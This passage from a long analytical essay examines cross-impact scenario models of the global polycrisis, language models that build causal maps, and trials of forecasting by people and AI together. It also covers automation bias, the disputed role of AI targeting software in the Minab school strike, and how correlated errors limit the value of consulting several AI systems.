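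This matrix has only two consistent scenarios. They are also called attractors, because a procedure called succession moves the other scenarios towards them. Succession changes inconsistent systems to their highest-scoring states, recalculates the totals, and repeats.

The result depends on how many systems change at a time. Under the "local" rule, only the most inconsistent system changes. In (B, A, C), system 1 falls short of its best total by 6 and system 3 by 2, so system 1 switches to A. That gives (A, A, C), which is consistent. Under the "global" rule, both inconsistent systems switch together, which gives (A, A, A). System 1 then switches back to B and system 3 back to C, so the procedure alternates between (B, A, C) and (A, A, A) forever.

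An attractor's weight is the number of scenarios that end up at it, including the attractor itself. Under the local rule, (A, A, C) has a weight of 5 and (B, A, A) has a weight of 7, which accounts for all twelve scenarios. Under the global rule, the same matrix gives them weights of only 2 and 4, and the other six scenarios never settle. Both counts assume that a system keeps its current state if that state ties for the highest total.

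Small changes to the scores can also remove an attractor. Suppose an expert revises the effects of 1A on system 3 from (−1, −2, 3) to (0, −2, 2), changing two scores by one point each. In (A, A, C), the totals for system 3 become (2, −3, 1). State A now scores higher than state C, so the scenario is no longer consistent, and (B, A, A) is the only attractor left.

### What the full model found

Of the 4,050,000 scenarios in version 3.0, 11 are consistent. Homer-Dixon describes three of them in detail:

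- In "Illiberal blocs", illiberal democracies belong to rival blocs, civil and proxy wars are common, growth is low and most energy comes from fossil fuels.
- In "Mad Max", central governments have failed, along with the economy and industrial food production.
- In "Hope", strong democracies cooperate under common rules, inequality is low, and technical breakthroughs have transformed energy and farming.

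All three have warming of 2.5 to 4°C by 2100.

Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, reported an earlier version, 2.5, which also had 11 consistent scenarios. The weights have changed a great deal since then:

| Scenario | Version 2.5, August 2025 | Version 3.0, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | 585,637 (14%) | 1,674,576 (41%) |
| Mad Max | 539,844 (13%) | 688,451 (17%) |
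| Hope | 11,118 (0.3%) | 51,733 (1.3%) |

The earlier version used the global rule. Its 11 weights add up to about 3.59 million, which leaves roughly 460,000 scenarios that reached none of the attractors, presumably because they entered cycles. Version 3.0 uses a local rule that also forbids implausible jumps. A high burden of disease must become medium before it becomes low. An economy can go from laissez-faire growth to uncontrolled failure in one move, but it needs two moves to return.

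The team must have changed the table as well as the succession rule, so the new rule may not be the only cause of the nearly fivefold increase in Hope's weight. In version 2.5, Mad Max had a low-carbon energy system that had shrunk, and now it runs mostly on fossil fuels. The succession rule can't have caused this, because it doesn't affect which scenarios are consistent. Between the two versions, Homer-Dixon gave Hope's weight as about 100,000 in a November webinar, according to the blog post *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025). He also said there that the choice of rule affects the outcomes, and called the model "somewhat crude".

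Some of the attractors are fragile too. Two of the largest in version 2.5 were identical except that one had 2.5 to 4°C of warming and the other more than 4°C. A system's totals depend only on the other ten systems, which were the same in both scenarios, so the two levels of warming must have tied. A single changed score could have removed either scenario. The software reports the smallest lead that any state in a scenario has over its closest alternative. This lead was zero for nine of the 11 scenarios, one for Mad Max and two for Hope. By this measure Hope, the optimistic scenario, was the most robust, although it attracted the fewest others.

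Homer-Dixon measures an attractor's stability differently, by adding up the totals of all its states. On that measure, Mad Max scores 103, Hope 85 and Illiberal blocs 66. But an attractor with a high sum can still be fragile. In the small example, (A, A, C) has a sum of 8 and (B, A, A) has a sum of 5, yet only (A, A, C) disappeared when two scores changed by a point.

### Are consistent scenarios the likeliest futures?

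Homer-Dixon and colleagues say that consistent scenarios "represent the world's most probable futures" because they are stable, but that conclusion does not follow from the calculation.

A weight counts all starting points equally, so a world that combines great power war with strong global government and low inequality counts as much as today's world. The real world has only one starting point, and the number of others that lead to Mad Max doesn't affect where it leads. Homer-Dixon reports that one of the scenarios that lead to Hope is only two social and two material steps from the present. Hope could therefore be within reach even though only 1.3% of scenarios lead there. The team is now looking for plausible routes, which is a more sensible use of the model than treating the weights as probabilities.

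The weights also depend on how the modellers divide the world into systems and states. If they split "low violence" into two states, the model would have 4.86 million scenarios instead of 4.05 million, and the weights would change even though the world had not. An earlier description of the model, the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, has ten systems instead of 11.

Another problem is that the scores don't measure the size of an effect. According to Homer-Dixon's slides, a 3 means high confidence that one state promotes another, whether the effect would be large or small. A small effect can therefore score higher than an enormous one if people are more confident that it exists. If a collapse of world order had a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war, few experts would be confident that it promotes one, but that 5% chance could matter more than everything else in the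 table.

For global catastrophic risk, the method's most serious limitation is that it identifies only lasting conditions. None of the 11 consistent scenarios in version 2.5 includes a great power war, because the other ten systems do not sustain such a war in any of them. But a nuclear war could be over in a day and still kill hundreds of millions of people. The model also barely covers pandemics and advanced AI. Its closest measures are the overall burden of disease and whether the rollout of information technology is limited, managed or unmanaged.

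Succession is what the webinar report calls "an analogue of time", not the order of real events. A chain of steps from the present to Mad Max has no dates, and in 2040 the world could easily be between two stable conditions.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues defend the model as a deliberately crude look at the whole. They believe the main forces shaping the future don't depend much on the details of each mechanism, and that careful construction can keep errors in the scores from leaning in one direction, so that they tend to cancel out. This is reasonable for random errors, since each total adds up ten scores, but errors that come from the team's shared beliefs don't cancel out. The team acknowledges that its values inevitably affect its judgements, and is testing the model for bias. It also plans to publish the whole table with reasons for every score, so that critics can substitute their own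 scores.

At the webinar, Homer-Dixon said that without democratic government "there appears no way there", meaning to Hope. This conclusion depends on what the team thinks democracies and autocracies bring about. The best test of the results would be to have people with very different politics fill in the table. If they still found the same three futures, the finding would be much more impressive. For now, the model shows what one group's beliefs imply when taken together, which is useful because nobody could work that out in their head. An analyst who wants probabilities needs another method, such as the one Roponen and Salo propose in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*.

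### Modelling a cascade in economic terms

In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) tried to include time and the size of the damage. They asked how many disasters it would take to put humanity on a path to extinction. Their model projects 19 indicators, including economic output and trade, to 2075. It covers five disasters: a technological boom that ends in collapse, a climate catastrophe, runaway AI, leaks of synthetic organisms from laboratories, and a world war.

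The single-disaster scenarios mostly assumed lower growth rates, using the Great Depression as a guide to how long the effects would last. The world economy usually recovered within 25 years. The combined scenarios assumed negative growth and little recovery before 2075, and a "monster scenario" with every disaster also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3. Under these assumptions, the economy did not recover by 2075.

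This result is close to being an assumption, because the model allows little recovery in the first place. The number of disasters needed also varies within the paper. It is three to five in the abstract, with a modest interaction, five to seven in the discussion, if two disasters together do only twice the damage of one, and two or more in the conclusion. The number depends mostly on how strongly the modellers assume that disasters amplify each other, which is what one would want to learn from such a model.

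Economic output is also a poor guide to survival. In Undheim and Ahmad's climate scenario, a drought destroys half of the world's food production in 2055, yet economic output recovers by 2075. They acknowledge that even their monster scenario does not end in extinction and that future work should model deaths. The Polycrisis Core Model has no dates or quantities, but a critic can dispute its assumptions about interaction score by score. Undheim and Ahmad express much of what they assume about interaction through a few growth rates and a multiplier.

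In *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (2025), Gambhir, Albert and colleagues doubt that any one model would be enough. They examined the food and energy crises of 2008 and 2022 and reviewed methods for studying such crises, from informal narratives to computer simulations. No method covered everything that had mattered in 2008 and 2022. Simulations often left out political power, such as who can ban exports or profit from a shortage. Narratives included it but could not show how fast a crisis would spread. They also warn of the "hawkmoth effect", in which a model with perfect data can still give very inaccurate results because its structure is slightly wrong. For example, it might omit a process that is negligible now but later becomes dominant.

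Gambhir and colleagues therefore propose a procedure for combining methods, with seven steps and seven general practices. Analysts map the systems and who holds power in them, look for stresses and possible triggers, work out how crises might spread with and without a response, and revise their work as conditions change. Throughout, they should involve the people most at risk, try to find their own biases, and say plainly what nobody can know. The procedure captures much of what happened in the crises of 2008 and 2022, but this is a weak test because Gambhir and colleagues studied those crises to design it.

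Carrying out every step could take weeks or months, or longer if it requires new computer models. Much of the work is reading, listing and comparing, which language models do quickly.

### Causal maps from text

The study that comes closest to modelling a global catastrophe with AI is *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026). It uses an essay by the political scientist Graham Allison about the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. The researchers divided the essay into overlapping pieces and had Google's Gemini 3.1 turn each piece into a causal map. The model listed everything in the text that could increase or decrease, dropped whatever had no causal link to anything else, and gave each link a strength between −1 and 1.

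Such a map can be run like a simple simulation. At each step, a factor's new level depends on the current levels of its causes, each multiplied by the strength of its link:

*C*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = Φ(Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*t*) *e*ᵢⱼ)

Here *C*ᵢ(*t*) is the level of factor *i* at step *t*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the strength of its effect on factor *j*, and Φ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The user can hold one factor at a high level and see where the others settle. When Panda and colleagues held the rising power's ambition and sense of entitlement high, seven of eight maps ended in some type of war.

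This does not mean that war between the United States and China has a seven in eight chance, because all eight maps come from the same essay about how such rivalries lead to war. Their agreement suggests that the model captured Allison's argument, but it is not evidence that the argument is right. *Beyond DAGs* (2019), an earlier project in which researchers mapped the same thesis by hand with 17 factors, warns that frequent war outcomes in such a model do not make war probable.

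The same caution applies to benchmarks for this kind of work. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) and *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) test how well language models turn written causal claims into diagrams. Doing this accurately lets a small team turn a large literature into diagrams that the team can check. But an accurate diagram also reproduces the mistakes in its source. For example, a language model that accurately transcribed Tooze's picture of the polycrisis would include the arrows that Smith thinks are wrong.

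Some systems build causal maps without a source text. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes one in which a language model chooses topics, generates causal questions about them and answers with plausible causes and effects. The system then combines the answers into maps that cover many fields. These maps could help an analyst notice links between fields that specialists rarely discuss together. But they contain whatever the language model absorbed in training, and it is hard to trace a claim back to evidence.

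### A comparison with human experts

In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) compared a language model's causal analysis with one made by people. The human analysis, a 2012 Swedish study of how clothes travel from China to shops in the Nordic countries, had identified 26 factors, such as fuel prices and competition between transport companies. Pehlke and Jansen gave GPT-5 a short description of the problem, without the factors, and ran the whole analysis 100 times.

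In each run, the model proposed factors while playing several stakeholders, then merged duplicates. It scored how strongly each factor affects every other, from 0 to 3, and in which direction. In the resulting table, the sum of a factor's row shows how much it affects the others, and the sum of its column shows how much they affect it. The method uses these sums to assign each factor one of four roles. An "active" factor, for example, influences others more than average and is influenced less than average, so it may be a good place to intervene.

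On average, the model found 55.5% of the factors in the human study, though single runs ranged from 23% to 81%. It found 62.9% of the 18 factors about the transport system and 38.8% of the eight about companies' internal affairs, which the prompt had not mentioned. It gave the factors it found the same role as the human study did 57% of the time, so in a typical run only about eight of the 26 factors appeared with the same role.

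That seems poor, but it is hard to judge how poor. If the four roles were equally common, guessing would produce 25% agreement. Another group of human experts might not have matched the Swedish study any better, and Pehlke and Jansen had no second human group for comparison. On the other hand, they counted a factor as found if the model's name for it was reasonably similar in meaning, and one broad factor could match several human ones. The Swedish report may also have been in GPT-5's training data.

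A separate quality rating is less informative. A version of GPT-5 graded all the analyses and gave the AI ones an average of 92.97 out of 100, almost the same as the human study's 93. But it was grading the work of a closely related model, and it mostly assessed whether an analysis was complete and well organised, which an analysis can be even if it gets the causes wrong.

Pehlke and Jansen did not compare individual scores in the table with human scores. Cross-impact balance analysis depends on these individual scores, and the small example shows how much a one-point difference can matter.

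### Filling in and testing a whole table

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had AI do a complete cross-impact balance analysis of Germany's energy transition to 2050. Gemini 3 Flash Preview alone simulated five experts on subjects such as energy policy, technology and public opinion. It chose 15 factors with three states each, then scored every pair. That makes 45 states and 1,890 scores, slightly more than in the Polycrisis Core Model. The simulated experts were told to argue before agreeing, and their transcripts run to more than 250,000 words.

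Ross and Ross say that the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. But they did not compare the scores with a human panel's, so nobody knows how good they are. One model also simulated all five experts, and Ross and Ross suggest that different models could do this instead. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) tried something similar with two models from different companies, GPT-4o and Claude. One drafted a causal diagram, and the other checked for contradictions and hidden common causes.

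The most useful part of the German study may be how it handled uncertain scores. The model rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. The researchers then ran the analysis 10,000 times with random changes to the scores, making larger changes where confidence was lower. The standard deviation of these changes ranged from 0.2 points at the highest confidence to 1.5 at the lowest. They also made random changes of about 0.3 points throughout the table to see how often a scenario stayed consistent.

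In the small example, the scenario (A, A, C) is consistent only if state C of system 3 keeps its one-point lead over state A, which depends on four scores. If every score has an independent, normally distributed error, the scenario stays consistent about 95% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.3 points, but only about 60% of the time when it is 1.5 points. Anyone could run the same test on the Polycrisis Core Model once its table is public, and the results would be more informative than a single list of 11 attractors.

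Random changes can't reveal a mistake that affects the whole table. If a model consistently overestimates how much governments can achieve, nearly every altered version of the table will contain the same error. Ross and Ross also note that their method still looks for stable conditions and does not represent sudden breaks. It would therefore have the same difficulty with a short nuclear war.

Analysts can also check whether a model's judgements are compatible with each other. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) applies this check to a language model's answers about how strongly one country-level indicator affects another, using different pairs such as population density and literacy.

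*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a rule for the probability of a chain of events. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of a war, a 50% chance of a famine if the war happens, and a 20% chance of a pandemic if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%. If the model answers 4% when asked directly about all three, at least one of its four answers is wrong, though the check can't show which. This check uses the conditional answers directly, so unlike a check on the overall chance of a pandemic, it can expose a large error in them even when the war is unlikely.

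AI forecasters could also replace the scores with probabilities. For each of the 45 states in the Polycrisis Core Model, an analyst would ask how likely each state of the other ten systems would be if it came about. That makes 450 questions, more than most experts would have the patience to answer carefully. At $8 each, the price of Alexander's forecast about colds, they would cost $3,600. The answers would distinguish a 5% chance of war from a 0.1% chance, which scores from −3 to +3 cannot do. But AI forecasters are known to be weak at conditional questions, and separating causes from coincidences would still take careful wording.

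None of these studies compares a language model with experts on how global catastrophes affect one another. The Cascade Institute's team could do this fairly easily by having several language models and a second group of human experts fill in its table without seeing the team's scores. If the models' scores differed from the team's no more than the second group's did, that would be a reason to use models for first drafts, though not proof that anyone's scores were right. The team could then change scores at random to find which disagreements affect the attractors, and the experts could spend their time on those.

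## Do people judge better with an AI forecaster's help?

People usually judge better with an AI system's help than without it, but in many experiments they would have done even better by leaving the decision to the AI. Detecting this requires scoring the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Researchers call it augmentation when the pair beats the person alone, and synergy when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Many studies never score the AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

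*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why the difference matters. People classified hotel reviews as real or fake and identified birds by species, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
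| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's advice helped people with both tasks, but they would have scored four points higher on the hotel reviews if they had accepted every answer it gave. Most analysts would probably also do better by accepting the AI's answers on short-run forecasting questions, where AI now roughly matches superforecasters.

### Trials with forecasters

In the best-known trial, run in November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third, given to the control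 group, was an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

People who used the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's. Those who used the deliberately bad assistant had errors 28% smaller, and the difference between the two assistants' users could easily be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the bad one was further off on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

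Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model may help even if its numbers are poor. But most of the result may come from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The bad assistant's users made this mistake less often, and their median answer was about 100,000 times as high as the other groups' and much closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers decided to remove the question only after seeing the results, so this explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

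The hash-rate question also shows people failing to use useful advice. The good assistant's forecast was 49% too low, which is poor but much better than an answer in the wrong units. Presumably, many of its users either never asked it for a number or ignored the one it gave.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers did not score the assistants alone on the same scale as the participants. It therefore shows that a strong model helps more than a weak one that refuses to forecast, but it cannot show whether a person and a model together forecast better than either does alone.

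*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with all three scores. Students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three on live Polymarket questions, and each person entered their own forecast. Some teams had no AI, and others had one of four models, from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

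| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | | 0.035 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 0.055 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |

The 42 people who had AI scored about 0.136 on average, which is only slightly better than without AI and far worse than the AI alone. The nine who used the AI to confirm a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

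The nine successful users also scored much higher than the others on questionnaires about curiosity and intellectual humility, so people who copied their method might not get the same results. Some of the numbers are also odd. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers should have scored close to the AI, but their score was nearly twice the AI's. Scores in the group without AI had a standard deviation of less than 0.01, although chance should have made them vary much more, because each team answered a random ten of the 30 questions. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

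An AI assistant can also supply facts without giving a forecast. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which groups of four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes to discuss an upcoming game. Half of the groups had an AI agent that followed the chat, identified missing information, searched the web and posted what it found. The agent reduced the average error in predicting who would win by 25%, and groups with the agent picked the winner 76% of the time, compared with 60% for groups without it. It made no clear difference to predictions of the total number of runs.

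The researchers point out that people were worse at predicting runs in the first place. Another possible explanation is that groups had to say whether the total would be above or below the bookmakers' figure, which already reflects most public information, so a few more facts from the web could hardly help. The questions about winners, by contrast, included games with a strong favourite that a quick search would reveal. Most of the researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes this kind of agent. The study did not test how well the agent would have predicted the games on its own.

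People and AI can also forecast separately and have their forecasts combined afterwards. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on the success of new ventures in which combining the best human expert's forecasts with the best model's was no more accurate than using the model's alone. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and models did better than groups of either kind. It also cites an experiment in which showing models the median human forecast made them 17 to 28% more accurate.

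None of these trials gave AI to superforecasters, who might use it best. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for "Superforecasters plus AI", and de Neufville writes that top forecasters already use AI for research. De Neufville also asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need, which only a trial with all three scores could answer.

### Why pairs often do worse than the AI alone

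Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them on tasks other than forecasting. Their October 2026 update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Both reviews measure differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

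| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If performance follows a bell curve, a *g* of −0.35 puts the average pair at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's solo performance. This figure comes from the small minority of experiments that tested the AI alone (54 in the 2026 review). AI agents also did nearly all the reading and data extraction for that review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate bodies of research show the same pattern.

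In the 2024 review, the result depended mostly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair beat both when the person was better (+0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI's advice is wrong, while people who are bad at it override the AI when it is right.

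Pairs did worse at decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), than at creative work such as writing or making images (+0.19, though this gain could be due to chance). In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. Pairs may also have done badly at decisions partly because the AI was already better at them than the person. The 2026 review found that AI outperformed people by more on decisions than on creative tasks. Forecasting resembles a decision task, but an analyst can divide it by having the AI find base rates and recent news, then looking for what the AI missed.

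A small calculation shows how a pair can beat the person and still lose to the AI. Suppose the final forecast is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the person's forecast and 1 − *w* on the AI's. If *H* and *A* are their Brier scores and *r* is the correlation between their errors, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the average scores

*w*²*H* + (1 − *w*)²*A* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*√(*AH*).

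With scores of 0.15 for the person and 0.06 for the AI, and a correlation of 0.3, this gives:

| Weight on the person's forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% (AI alone) | 0.060 |
| 21% (the best weight) | 0.054 |
| 45% | 0.063 |
| 59% | 0.076 |
| 100% (person alone) | 0.150 |

The much weaker forecaster can still improve the result, but only with a small weight, and people tend to give themselves a larger one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made a forecast, saw a recommendation from a personal AI assistant, and then moved on average 41% of the way towards it, leaving 59% of the weight on their own forecast. A second estimation method puts that weight at 45%. In this example, either weight would greatly improve the person's score, but it would still be worse than the AI's.

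The best weight on the person's forecast also shrinks as the correlation rises, because the two forecasters then make more of the same errors. Here that weight reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.63.

This suggests that human help may lose its value as AI improves. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where they say a human partner made a key difference between about 1994 and 2004, but not once computers had become much stronger. Forecasts about interacting catastrophes may be at an earlier stage, though nobody has tested this. AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, so a good human analyst might still outperform them there, and human-AI pairs have tended to beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two.

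### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when the available evidence contradicts it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20 and 45%. Even the more experienced radiologists were misled, though less often.

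A better AI can make people less careful. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), which the same paper summarises, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. This is a particular danger with rare catastrophes, because an AI forecaster may be right about ordinary events for years, and its users may have stopped checking by the time it makes a serious mistake.

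Another suspected cause is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. In the *Strategic Advice* experiment, people moved about as far towards a human expert's number (44% of the way) as towards the personal AI's, and their final forecasts were more accurate on average. That looks more like sensible learning than bias, but to isolate anchoring, researchers would have to show people numbers that they knew to be worthless and see whether their forecasts still moved.

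Many people worry that language models persuade people of wrong answers by explaining them fluently. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference to how well human-AI pairs performed. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons. Neither result shows what happens when a well-written explanation supports a wrong answer. To test that, an experiment would have to vary the quality of the writing separately from the quality of the answer.

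People may also lose the skill to forecast, or to notice errors, if they stop practising. The 2026 review does not cover long-term effects on skill. It cites a high school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), whose title states that generative AI without guardrails "can harm learning". But failing to learn a skill is different from losing one, and schoolwork is very different from forecasting. Ming measured brain activity in seven volunteers and found less of a signal sometimes linked to mental effort in those who mostly adopted the AI's answers. This is far too little evidence to show a loss of skill. Showing one would require testing the same forecasters without AI before and after months of using it.

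People also commonly make the opposite error of ignoring a better forecaster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people discount AI advice when it is right. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a large field experiment on retail demand, in which automated forecasts did best without human adjustment when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. A manager might feel that human judgement was most needed in those conditions.

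Warning people against trusting AI can therefore make their forecasts worse. They need to know when to trust it, which they can't learn from general advice to be more or less sceptical.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The danger is greatest when people must make many serious decisions quickly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent.

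American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications into one picture, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. Maven is not a forecaster. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war.

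Press reports agree most on the outdated intelligence. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* cites a person familiar with the military's preliminary findings, who said in March that the coordinates came from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that newer satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance added to the site, and public information showed a school there, but reviewers with only the old record would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

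The role of AI is disputed. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes included overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old images and staffing cuts. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the cuts affected staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

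These accounts can be partly reconciled, because software can work as programmed when it displays an old record, and people can still rely on it too much by accepting that record without checking it. The public evidence doesn't show whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only passed on an existing entry. It also doesn't show whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images, or whether analysts with more time would have made one. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

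The same mistake could have happened without AI, since the record had been wrong for years. To show that Maven made such mistakes more likely, investigators would have to compare error rates for similar targets with and without it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm to civilians. But deaths could also rise because the military carries out more strikes.

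Some targeting experts want an automated check that compares each target with public sources such as Google Maps and alerts a person when the information doesn't match, according to The Decoder. Such a check could have caught this error because it uses information from outside the military's database. A second reviewer using the same outdated record would probably have approved the strike too.

### Working practices

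People are often advised to write down their own estimate before looking at the AI's. Participants in the *Strategic Advice* experiment did this and then improved, but no comparison group saw the AI's forecast first, so the order may have made no difference. Ming's pilot suggests that making an estimate first isn't enough, because the people who began with a guess and used the AI to check it had the worst scores.

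Recording the first estimate, the AI's forecast and the final forecast also lets an analyst score all three later. Suppose the final forecasts beat the AI's by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average difference would reach two standard errors after about 100 resolved questions. An analyst who finds that their changes make the AI's forecasts worse should make fewer of them. But almost all of the recorded questions would be ordinary ones, and someone who should defer to the AI about next month's inflation may still have good reason to overrule it about a pandemic after a nuclear war.

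Some indirect evidence supports asking the AI for reasons and counter-evidence. The baseball groups did better with an agent that supplied relevant facts, and the most accurate people in Ming's pilot looked for what the market and the model might have missed. But no trial has randomly assigned some forecasters to ask for counter-evidence and others not to. The evidence for dividing the work is similarly modest. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies also differed in other ways.

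Ming also tested withholding the answer, giving another 30 people a small model that only asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Nine of them (30%, up from 21%) reasoned with it productively and scored 0.042. But the people who would otherwise have copied the AI's answer scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI, while their counterparts with ordinary models scored 0.104. Almost everyone disliked the small model, rating their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10. A tool like this may be worth using for training, but it reduces accuracy when the model's answer is good.

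Dell'Acqua's result with the recruiters suggests a different safeguard: planting known errors among the AI's forecasts to see whether analysts catch them. This would show who had stopped checking and might keep people alert. It would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on them, and its value for forecasting is untested.

Keeping some practice without AI has the least direct evidence, but it takes little effort if an analyst does, say, one question in ten unaided. The analyst could also detect a decline in skill by comparing those forecasts with ones they made on similar questions before they began using AI.

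## What happens when everyone relies on the same few AI systems?

An analyst who doubts an AI system's forecast can ask a second system, and will feel more confident if the two agree. But language models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weak evidence that the forecast is right. When governments, aid agencies and companies consult the same few models, they can all make the same error, and a single outage or successful manipulation can affect them all.

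### Why ten forecasters can be worth less than two

Averaging forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If ten forecasters each have an error variance of 100 and their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 10.

Now suppose any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6. Each error then has a shared part with a variance of 60 and an individual part with a variance of 40. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the individual variance to 4 but leaves the shared variance at 60, for a total of 64. The ten forecasters are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones (100/64).

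If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's (1965) work on survey sampling.

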